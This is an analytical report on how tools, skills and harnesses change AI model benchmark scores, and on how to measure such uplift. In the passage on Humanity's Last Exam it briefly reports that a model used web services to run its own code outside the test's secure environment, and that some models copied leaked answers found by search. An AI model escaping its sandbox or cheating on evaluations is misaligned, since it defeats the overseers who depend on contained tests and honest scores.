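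Some of the difference between harnesses comes from how often the agent opens the skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of its runs in Gemini CLI and 54% in OpenHands. But this doesn't explain the result for Opus 4.7, which opened skills slightly less often in Claude Code than in OpenHands and still gained more in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 opened skills in 84% of its OpenHands runs and gained only 8.4 points.

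Task selection is another problem. Reviewers tried each proposed task on several agents, with and without skills, and rejected it if the skills made no measurable difference. This raises the average uplift above what an unfiltered set of tasks would give. It may also distort how uplift varies with model ability, because the filter removes tasks that the reviewers' agents always solved or always failed, with or without skills. The remaining tasks suit models about as capable as those agents, so a peak in uplift among mid-ability models could partly reflect which agents the reviewers used.

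### Small models with skills against larger ones without

Li and colleagues claim that smaller models with skills can match larger ones without them. The results for MiniMax M2.7 support this, since it scored 34.9% with skills while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without, though the 2.2-point difference is well within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4 Mini scored 41.4% with skills, about ten points below the 51.5% that GPT-5.5 scored without them in the same harness.

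In both pairs, the stronger model gained more from the skills, by 8.9 points for GLM and 4.3 for GPT-5.5, so the skills complemented ability even where the weaker model caught up. Most other comparisons between models from the same developer, all in OpenHands, show the same pattern. MiniMax M3 gained 6.5 points more than M2.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 14.9 more than Flash Lite, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 6.0 more than V4 Flash, although the two DeepSeek models had almost the same base score.

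The order reverses among the Claude models, where Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 points, Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 and Opus 4.8 gained 8.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash is another exception, because it had a higher base score than Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands but gained much less.

### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether three strong models, running in their developers' harnesses, could write their own skills instead of relying on experts. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. Compared with using no skills, the self-written skills lowered scores by 8.1 points for Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-written skills had raised scores on the same tasks by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

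Li and colleagues read a sample of the runs to find out why. In Claude Code, the agent wrote its skill and solved the task in a single run, and writing the skill sometimes left too little of the run for solving the task. In one file-conversion task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing its skill but saved it only in a temporary folder, and the run ended before it submitted anything.

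Some skills also contained confident mistakes. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent's skill insisted that the measurements were in millimetres and converted them accordingly. The solver ran the supplied script without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example is less damning than it looks.)

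In Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver usually ignored the skills, never mentioning them in ten of the twelve runs examined. Unread skills can't explain an 11-point drop in score, and the runs missing from this test could account for at most about three points, so the cause of most of the loss in those two harnesses is unclear.

The size of the loss also differs between editions of SkillsBench. *SoK*, a survey of skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), cites the first edition, in which self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points. The average gain from expert-written skills hardly changed, going from 16.2 to 16.6 points.

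Weaker models also do poorly at writing skills. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, had three weak models revise existing skills for their own use. Their average score fell from 0.294 to 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the much stronger Kimi K3 revised the same skills, the weak models' average rose to 0.387. Similarly, weaker agents using website tools generally gained most from those written by the strongest author.

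### Tessl's test of 500 skills

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* comes from Tessl, a company that runs a skill registry and so has an interest in showing that skills work. Its researchers used AI agents to generate about 1,000 tasks from the content of about 500 published skills. The researchers tested 19 combinations of model and harness on these tasks, with and without the skills. In the runs with skills, the agents were told in the prompt that relevant skills were available.

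Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each result two scores from 0 to 100, one for completing the goal and one for following the preferences in the skill, such as which software library to use. The overall score is the average of the two. Goal completion is the fairer measure because the preference score favours runs with a skill, though the tasks also come from the skills.

| Model | Overall score without skill | Overall gain | Goal completion without skill | Gain in goal completion |
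|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.4 | 19.7 | 85.3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4 | 22.1 | 89.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.6 | 16.2 | 93.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 63.0 | 18.9 | 85.3 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.7 | 14.8 | 89.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 | 13.9 | 92.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.4 | 16.5 | 88.3 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.1 | 18.4 | 88.3 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0 | 7.1 | 89.3 | 2.7 |
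| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32.1 | 5.5 | 45.7 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 48.2 | 8.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

In goal completion, the GPT and Claude models in the table follow the rule that smaller members of a model family gain more. They all closed between about half and 70% of their gap to a perfect score, so the smaller ones gained more mainly because they started with a larger gap. The rule doesn't hold for DeepSeek's two models or for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose overall gains were 13.0 and 18.1 points, respectively.

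Nvidia's Nemotron models had by far the most room to improve but gained very little. Across the whole study, the four models with overall base scores below 60 gained 10.0 points on average, compared with 16.8 for the other fifteen (again calculated for this report from the published scores). The paper suggests that the Nemotron models are too small or that their training lacked relevant examples.

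Kimi K2.6's result is more puzzling, because it started level with Sonnet 4.6 but gained only a third as much. The paper infers that Kimi doesn't use skills properly. Yet on SkillsBench it gained 20.6 points, more than average. Kimi ran in Claude Code for Tessl and in OpenHands for SkillsBench, so its weak Tessl result may come from the harness or the tasks.

Small models with skills caught up with larger ones here. GPT-5.4 nano with a skill scored 93.4 for goal completion at $0.08 per task, while the full GPT-5.4 without one scored 92.0 at $1.04. However, most models could complete most of these tasks without skills, so the small model had only a small gap to close.

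### Full marks and partial credit

SkillsBench requires a perfect result, whereas Tessl adds up marks for individual requirements. That difference alone can change which models seem to gain more. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored eight agents both ways on 842 tasks, also built from skills. Skills raised the share of tasks where the agent met every requirement by 19.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Haiku 4.5. But they raised the share of individual requirements met by between 5.1 and 7.4 points for all the models.

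An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each task has ten independent requirements, and a skill raises the chance of meeting each one by six percentage points for both a strong and a weak model. If the strong model improves from 85% to 91% on each requirement, its chance of meeting all ten rises from 20% to 39%. If the weak model improves from 70% to 76%, its chance rises only from 3% to 6%. The skill therefore complements capability under strict scoring, which requires all ten to be met, but helps both models equally under partial credit.

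This may be partly why the stronger model in a family tends to gain more on SkillsBench, while the smaller one more often gains more in Tessl's study. Strict scoring suits a user who can't accept a single error in a report, and partial credit suits someone who will correct the result anyway.

### Models that read a skill and don't follow it

Yang and colleagues tested seven models on 607 tasks from SkillsBench, Tessl's collection and a set of document-editing jobs. On average, every model gained a little from the skills, with no clear pattern by model strength. They then selected 103 tasks on which the strongest models gained 29.2 points and the weakest 1.2. Their selection rule required stronger models to gain at least ten points more than weak ones, so this gap is not evidence of a general trend.

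Their analysis of the failures is more useful. In 86% of the runs that weak models failed with a skill, the agent had broken a requirement stated in the skill. The small coding models failed in a similar way when they saw the right code and didn't submit it. A skill can also require abilities that the model using it lacks. *Skill Transfer* (2026) tested skills written around a strong agent's way of working, and in six of eight tests weaker agents scored lower with them than with no skill. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's score fell from 48.0% to 39.5%.

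*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) shows that a skill can harm one model but not another. For an exam-scheduling task, the skills recommend integer programming, a demanding optimisation method. A DeepSeek model passed all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them, while a GPT model in the same harness passed every run with them. All nine pairs of model and harness in the study improved on average with skills. But GPT gained between 3.45 and 8.43 points more than Qwen in the same harness, which widened the gap because GPT already had the higher base score.

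In other studies, however, weaker models had larger relative gains. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a 2026 survey, lists several of these studies but treats the pattern as a hypothesis, because they use different harnesses and define gains differently. It adds that the pattern can reverse for specialised skills if weaker models can't tell when to use them.

### Skills that agents must find for themselves

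In practice, users rarely attach the right skill to each request. Dong and colleagues point out that working agents now commonly have a library of skills, most of them irrelevant to the task. Liu and colleagues tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. At first the agents received the skills for each task, with or without an instruction to open them. Later they had to search a pool of about 34,000 published skills, which included the task's own skills in one test but not in another.

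| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |
| Right skills supplied, agent must open them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Right skills supplied, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches, right skills in the pool | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches, right skills missing | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |

Qwen and Claude benefited about equally when they had to open the skills, gaining 20.7 and 20.0 points. When they could choose whether to open them, Qwen gained 11.1 points and Claude gained 15.8.

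Most of the benefit disappeared when the pool didn't contain the right skills. Claude still scored 3.0 points higher than it did without skills, but Kimi scored 2.0 points lower and Qwen 0.8 points lower. Claude opened a skill in only 16% of these runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills. The usage figures fit that view, but the changes in score are small. Kimi's loss is about five runs out of 252, and each model had a different harness.

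Liu and colleagues also let the agents search the pool for help with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for which nobody had written special skills. Kimi gained 4.0 points and Claude 3.7, while Qwen lost 0.5, so the weaker models did not consistently do worse with imperfect skills.

In a further test, each agent attempted the task first, then rewrote the skills it had found to suit that task. This raised the gains on Terminal-Bench to 9.6 points for Kimi, 7.8 for Claude and 4.4 for Qwen, but required an extra attempt at every task. On SkillsBench with the right skills missing, the same procedure added 3.3 points for Kimi and 1.8 for Qwen, and made Claude slightly worse. The skills the agents found there were less relevant to the tasks, and rewriting them could not supply the missing expertise.

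## Published scores of frontier models with and without tools

Developers often publish a new model's benchmark scores both with and without tools. These pairs are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because they come from the companies that sell the models and the test conditions change between releases. But they cover some of the strongest models available. In eight pairs from April to September 2026 on a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, models that scored higher without tools mostly gained less from them.

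### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. They were designed to be difficult even for specialists and to have answers that a quick internet search would not find, so search is less useful here than on ordinary factual questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two test conditions, one in which the model can only reason and one in which it can also search the web, open pages and run code. Comparing the scores therefore shows the combined effect of these tools, but not how much of it comes from search and how much from code.

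The figures below for Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 come from that card. Those for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 come from R&D World (2026), which collected them from the developers' documents. DeepSeek's figures come from its model card, via LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Without tools | With tools | Uplift | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
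| GPT-5.5 | April | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | August | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 points | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 points | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points | 14% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points | 13% |
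| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points | 10% |

(DeepSeek's release month is inferred from the model's name.)

The table has eight pairs of scores but only seven models, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. GPT-6 Astra has no row because OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only a score with tools, 57.2%. The table also does not include Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, which performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

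Among the Claude models, tools added 8.1 points for the weakest, Opus 4.8, and 4.1 points for the strongest, Fable 5.1. The gain shrank as the starting score rose, except that Mythos Preview gained slightly more than Opus 5 from almost the same starting score. The trend over time is less regular. In order of release, the gains were 7.9 points, 8.1, between 5.5 and 6.0 for the two versions released in June, 7.0 and 4.1.

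Tools raised Fable 5.1's score by less than they raised Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5.1's smaller room for improvement explains less than half of the difference. With tools, Opus 4.8 closed 16% of its gap to a perfect score. At the same rate, Fable 5.1 would have gained 6.3 points, but it gained 4.1. The tools therefore look like substitutes for ability among the Claude models, whether the gain is measured in points or as a share of the gap closed.

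The four-point fall amounts to about 100 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but chance can exaggerate the pattern. If a model happens to score one point too high without tools, its measured uplift is one point too low. This would make models with high base scores seem to gain less even if there were no real difference.

### Why the Claude models' uplift may have shrunk

Most of the change came from better scores without tools. Between Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5.1 in September, the score without tools rose 4.1 points, while the score with tools rose 0.3. One possible reason is that the newer model can recall or work out much of what the older one had to look up.

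But the test also became stricter. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question with tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on that model's system card. Its harness summarised earlier work every 50,000 tokens to free up space. Fable 5.1 had a limit of 1 million tokens and no such summaries. If the extra tokens helped Mythos Preview find answers, the smaller budget explains part of the fall in uplift.

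Anthropic also restricted the tool that opens web pages so that Fable 5.1 could open only addresses that had appeared in its searches or on pages it had read. The company adopted this rule after finding that a model could use web services to run its own code outside the test's secure environment. The rule may also stop a model from reaching a useful page by guessing its address.

Leaked answers can distort either score. Some websites discuss the exam's questions, so a model may find an answer by searching instead of working it out. Anthropic blocks known sites of this kind, has another model check the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if it came from such a source. In February, Anthropic (2026) improved these checks for the older Opus 4.6, found three more cases of cheating, and lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Known cheating is therefore too rare to explain uplifts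 of several points, though the checks can miss answers leaked on sites that nobody has identified.

A blocklist doesn't help if the answers were in the model's training data. The model could then answer from memory even without tools, which would raise its no-tools score and leave less for the tools to add. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on discussions of the exam. Leaks of this kind would therefore produce the same pattern as growing ability, and the published scores can't separate the two.

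The exam may also have a practical ceiling below 100%, for instance if some of its reference answers are wrong. If the highest achievable score were 75%, a figure chosen only for illustration, tools would have closed 32% of Opus 4.8's remaining gap (8.1 of 25.2 points) and 29% of Fable 5.1's (4.1 of 14.1). On that assumption, the two models used the tools about equally well, and almost all of the fall in uplift came from Fable 5.1 having fewer questions left that tools could help with.

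### BrowseComp

BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, so unlike Humanity's Last Exam, it makes searching the main task. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists these scores:

| Model | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

The page gives no scores without web access, so the uplift from web search can't be calculated from these figures. A model without the web would have to remember an obscure fact or guess it. If all four models would score near zero without it, nearly all of each score would be uplift, and the better searcher would gain more. Web search would then complement ability, and Astra would gain about four points more than Fable 5. This gap can't grow much, because every model on the list already scores close to 90%.

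The ranking of the models also depends on the benchmark. Astra beats Fable 5 by 4.1 points on BrowseComp but trails it by 6.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Both tests involve the web, but the exam also requires specialist knowledge and reasoning once the model has found something relevant.

Two Claude models can be properly compared across harnesses on BrowseComp, because R&D World lists each model's scores with a single agent and with several. Adding agents raised Mythos 5 from 88.0% to 93.3% and Opus 4.8 from 84.3% to 88.5%. Although Mythos 5, the stronger model, had less room to improve, it gained more percentage points (5.3 against 4.2) and closed more of its gap to a perfect score (44% against 27%). In this comparison, adding agents complements model capability.

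This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, and some of the benefit may come from using more compute on each question. On ProgramBench, a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs, Anthropic found that teams of Fable 5.1 agents could reach a given score faster than a single agent but used more tokens.

A newer model can get worse at searching while it improves at other work. All Things How, a technology site, compares Claude Opus 4.6 with its successor, Opus 4.7. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%, but the score on BrowseComp, with a budget of 10 million tokens, fell from 83.7% to 79.3%. The score for retrieving several details from a long text also fell, from 91.9% to 59.2%. This may explain the lower BrowseComp score, because a long search produces a lot of text to keep track of. Ranking the two models by coding ability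 would make web search look like a substitute for ability, when the stronger coder may just be worse at retrieving details from long text.

### Mathematics near a perfect score

Tools can add very little when a model already solves nearly every problem. One example is ArXivMath, a set of problems with definite final answers taken from recent research papers. It had 49 problems in June 2026, and Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 attempt each one four times with tools and four times without. The model scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them, a gain of about 2.6 points.

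Those percentages correspond to 179 and 184 correct answers out of 196 attempts. Tools reduced failures from 17 to 12, a net change of five that could easily be chance. Even if tools had fixed every failure, the score would have risen by only 8.7 points.

As a share of the remaining gap, though, the gain is fairly large. Mythos 5.1 closed 29% of its gap on ArXivMath, while Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and differs only in its safeguards, closed 10% on Humanity's Last Exam. In percentage points, the gain was smaller on ArXivMath (2.6) than on the exam (4.1) because the model had fewer mathematics problems left to solve. Comparing only the point gains would therefore make tools look less helpful for mathematics.

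Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 65.99% on ArXivMath without tools. If tools also closed 29% of its gap to 100%, it would gain 10 points, about four times as much as Mythos 5.1, without being any better at using them. When stronger models score near the ceiling, almost any useful tool therefore looks like a substitute for ability if gains are measured in percentage points.

Memorization may also have contributed to Mythos 5.1's high score without tools. The problems come from abstracts of papers posted in June 2026, and the model's training data run to the same month. Anthropic says that the data may include some of the abstracts and that it has not checked.

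### Comparing models from different developers

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but DeepSeek's model gained 6.5 points more from tools. That difference is larger than the range of gains among the Claude models. DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools on the model card, so the extra gain could come from the model, a better search engine, a larger token budget or weaker protection against leaked answers. Without these two models, the table would only show a trend within one company.

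Changing the harness alone can shift a model's score by more than any tool uplift in the table. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where a model has to find its way around unfamiliar environments. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3%.

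OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra compares Astra's 99.9%, from a harness with two changed settings, with Sol's 7.8% from the official harness. Sol scores 38.3% with the changed settings, which reduces the gap from about 92 points to about 62.

Combining scores from different testers causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 56.6% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 63.6% with them, an uplift of 7.0 points. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, scored Opus 5 at 53%. Subtracting that score from Anthropic's score with tools would give an uplift of 10.6 points, about 50% more.

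Safeguards can also change a score. When a question to Fable 5 triggers its safety filters, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. This happened in about 8% of the tasks that Artificial Analysis ran, mostly on scientific questions, including some from Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company kept the safeguards on when it tested Fable 5.1. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. This five-point difference is larger than Fable 5.1's gain from tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

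Developers also train newer models to use tools, so their uplift from tools reflects that training as well as general ability. OpenAI says that Astra combines advances in computer use with targeted training for professional work. But the scores of OpenAI's models on Humanity's Last Exam with tools have not risen with each release. AI Stats lists 58.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and Astra scored 57.2% in September.

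Astra's result also shows that it is hard to rank models by a single kind of strength. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored lower with tools than Fable 5.1 did without them.

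## Why a single uplift figure misleads, and what to measure instead

If a tool's effect depends on the model, one number can't describe it. An uplift figure changes with which models are averaged, whether the analyst credits the model or the tool first, and the scale of measurement. Chance errors can also make strong models seem to gain less than they do. Publishing every model's score in every tool condition avoids most of these problems, but measuring how uplift differs between models takes many more runs than measuring average uplift.

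### Averages that describe no model

In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, replacing Python with the full set of fault-diagnosis tools changed the four Qwen models' scores by +30.9, +14.4, +33.6 and −7.4 points. The average, +17.9 points, is more than three points away from all four results and has the wrong sign for the strongest model, Qwen3.7-Plus. The average also depends on the choice of models. Without Qwen3.7-Plus, it would be +26.3 points.

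The 7.4-point loss is an average over three test systems. With the full toolset, Qwen3.7-Plus gained 1.6 points on the system with 12 services but lost 12.2 on the one with 15 and 11.4 on the one with 64.

Averages can hide even larger differences. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. Across all models and benchmarks, it lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, changes that average to a gain of one point.

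These shifts may not reflect real changes in how safely the models behave. Map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it splits multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions can change a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. But the opposite results for Opus and Llama show that the harness's average effect is a poor predictor of its effect on any one model.

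### Dividing credit between the model and the tools

Suppose a company replaces Qwen3-8B and Python with Qwen3.7-Plus and the full diagnosis toolset. Its success rate at finding the faulty service rises from 14.8% to 78.0%. Because both the model and the tools changed, this 63.2-point gain doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

| | Python | Full toolset | Effect of the toolset |
|---|---|---|---|
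| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 45.7% | +30.9 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 78.0% | −7.4 points |
| Effect of the better model | +70.6 points | +32.3 points | −38.3 points |

If the company adds the tools first, they contribute 30.9 points and the better model adds another 32.3. If it upgrades the model first, the model contributes 70.6 points and the tools subtract 7.4. The total gain is 63.2 points either way, but the tools' contribution differs by 38.3 points, which is the size of the interaction.

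The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives a single figure by averaging a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. For the tools, this gives (30.9 − 7.4) / 2 = 11.75 points, and for the model, 51.45. The two values sum to the total gain from making both changes, but neither predicts the effect of making only one. Someone who already uses Qwen3.7-Plus and adds the tools will lose 7.4 points. A toolset that added exactly 11.75 points to both models would have the same Shapley value, even though its effect would not depend on the model.

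A tool's effect also depends on which other tools the model has. Adding the analysis tools to the data tools raised Qwen3.7-Plus's score from 52.7% to 64.0%. But removing the analysis tools from the full toolset also raised its score, from 78.0% to 83.6%, because they competed with the diagnosis tools. The analysis tools would therefore appear useful in an experiment that adds components one at a time, but harmful in an ablation of the finished system.

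### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Percentage points are only one way to measure a gain. Another is log-odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a model that solves 80% of tasks has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

They are zero at a success rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Two of Li and colleagues' SkillsBench results, both from the OpenHands harness, show why the choice matters:

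| | MiniMax M2.7 | GPT-5.5 | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without skills | 18.1% | 51.5% | |
| With skills | 34.9% | 67.3% | |
| Gain in percentage points | 16.8 | 15.8 | MiniMax, the weaker model |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.89 | 0.66 | MiniMax, the weaker model |
| Normalized gain | 20.5% | 32.6% | GPT-5.5, the stronger model |

The skills are substitutes for ability on the first two scales and complements on the third. The difference of one percentage point is well within the margin of error.

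Each scale suits a different question. Percentage points count the extra tasks solved, which matters most to a user if every task is worth the same. Normalized gain is the share of remaining failures that the tool removes. Log-odds are appropriate if we assume that ability, task difficulty and help from a tool add up. Under that assumption, a tool that adds one unit of log-odds for every model raises a 5% score to 12.5%, a 50% score to 73% and a 90% score to 96%. These gains are 7.5, 23 and 6 percentage points, so uplift rises and then falls as the starting score increases, even though the tool's effect on log-odds is the same for every model.

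Some interactions survive any reasonable change of scale, and a little algebra shows which ones. Let the weak model score *a* without the tool and *b* with it, and let the strong model score *c* without it and *d* with it. On any scale *f* that keeps higher scores higher, the interaction is

[f(d) − f(c)] − [f(b) − f(a)].

If the tool helps the weak model and harms the strong one, then f(b) − f(a) is positive and f(d) − f(c) is negative on every such scale, so the interaction is always negative.

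Rearranging the same terms gives

[f(d) − f(b)] − [f(c) − f(a)],

which is the strong model's lead with the tool minus its lead without it. If the strong model leads without the tool and falls behind with it, the interaction is again negative on every scale.

If the tool helps both models and the strong model stays ahead, *a* is the lowest of the four scores, *d* is the highest, and *b* and *c* lie between them. Stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others can then always make f(b) + f(c) equal f(a) + f(d), which makes the interaction zero. Stretching the scale further reverses the interaction's sign.

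The result also applies to normalized gain, because ranking by normalized gain gives the same order as ranking by the difference in the logarithm of the failure rate.

The fault-diagnosis result passes this test because the toolset helped Qwen3-8B and hurt Qwen3.7-Plus. Gu and colleagues' phone experiment also passes. GPT-5.3 Codex trailed MiniMax M2.7 without the added tools and overtook it with them, so no change of scale can make MiniMax's gain larger than Codex's. The two SkillsBench results fail the test, as the table shows.

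Bellam's study of coding tools is an intermediate case. The tools helped both the 4-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion one, and the larger model stayed ahead, so some scale could make their gains equal. Still, the smaller model gained more on all three common scales: 10.1 points against 2.6, 0.75 log-odds against 0.12, and a normalized gain of 11% against 4%. Using an unusual scale to overturn that result would require a good justification.

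All of this applies to true scores, but a small reversal in measured scores may be due to chance. Log-odds can also mislead when a score is an average over easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, for an average of 50%. A tool that adds one unit of log-odds on every task raises the average to only 55.3%, which looks like a gain of 0.21 units. Statisticians can avoid this error by modeling the log-odds of solving each task instead of converting the average.

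### How chance makes strong models seem to gain less

A lucky run without the tool makes a model look both stronger and less helped by the tool, so a plot of uplift against base score tends to slope downwards even if the tool helps every model equally. The steepness of this false slope depends on how noisy the scores are.

Let T be the variance of the models' true base scores and V the variance of the chance error in each measured one. If the true uplift is the same for every model, the expected slope is

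−V / (T + V).

Suppose the true scores and the error each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The slope is then −25 / 50 = −0.5, so a model that scores ten points higher than another will seem to gain five points less on average. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points instead, the slope is only −0.06. The effect is therefore largest when comparing closely matched models on small benchmarks.

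Chance differences between runs explain little of the decline in uplift among the Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, where uplift fell by about 0.33 points for each extra point of base score. With 2,500 questions, these differences have a standard deviation of at most about one point, which would produce a slope of about −0.07, roughly a fifth of the decline.

The remedy is to run the no-tool test twice, using one set of runs to rank the models and the other to calculate uplift. The errors in the two sets are independent, so they no longer create a slope between the models' rank and their uplift. Ranking the models by their scores on a different benchmark also works.

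### A preregistered test on GAIA

Few studies state in advance how uplift should change with ability. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models. Five models attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, three times each in each of three harnesses. The first harness was a basic loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. In the second, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. The third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

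For each model, Starace measured the gap between its best and worst harness. The Claude models give the clearest comparison, because they come from one developer and differ in strength. Haiku is the weakest and Opus the strongest:

| Gap between best and worst harness | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, runs with a software fault excluded | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
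| Level 2, runs with a software fault excluded | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |
| Level 2, all runs, errors counted as failures | 20 points | 10 points | 14 points |

The prediction held on the easier questions (Level 1) and failed on the harder ones (Level 2). A statistical test on both levels together confirmed that the effect of the harness differs between models, but not in the predicted direction. A plausible explanation is that Opus had little room to improve on Level 1, where it already answered 83% of the questions in the basic loop. On Level 2, it answered 56% in the basic loop and 84% in its best harness.

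The finding that Opus depended most on its harness is less secure because it rests on excluding runs that hit a fault in how the software handled fetched web pages. When all runs are included, Haiku has the largest gap on Level 2. The fault mostly affected the two planning harnesses. Runs that fetch many web pages may involve harder questions, so excluding the runs that hit the fault could make the planning harnesses look better than they are.

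The basic loop also had different tools from the planning harnesses. It had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of planning and tools.

The gap between the best and worst scores is also biased upward. It can't be negative, so chance alone produces a positive gap. If three harnesses work equally well and each score has an independent chance error of three points, the expected gap is about five points. GPT-5.5's gaps of four and six points could therefore be mostly noise. Comparing each harness's score with that of a fixed baseline harness avoids this bias.

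### Splitting variance between model and harness

Another way to measure the interaction is to run every model in every harness and split the variation in scores into differences between models, differences between harnesses, and the interaction, meaning that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Repeated runs of the same pair show how much of the variation is due to chance.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) did this with five open models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used three models, three harnesses and 100 coding tasks. It doesn't report the shares, but its published scores are enough to calculate them. The table's last row adds to the second paper's data a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below the average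 of the other three in every harness.

| Data | Model | Harness | Interaction | Chance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Coding tasks | 3% | 88% | 9%, including chance | |
| Coding tasks plus a weak model | 81% | 18% | 1%, including chance | |

Shares of variance apply only to the models and harnesses a study selected, which can make the two studies seem to disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so differences between models could explain little of the variation. Adding one weak model raises the model's share from 3% to 81% and cuts the interaction's share from 9% to 1%, even though the harness's effect on each of the original models stays the same.

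Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap rank when the harness changes, and find six reversals in nine comparisons. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 runs.

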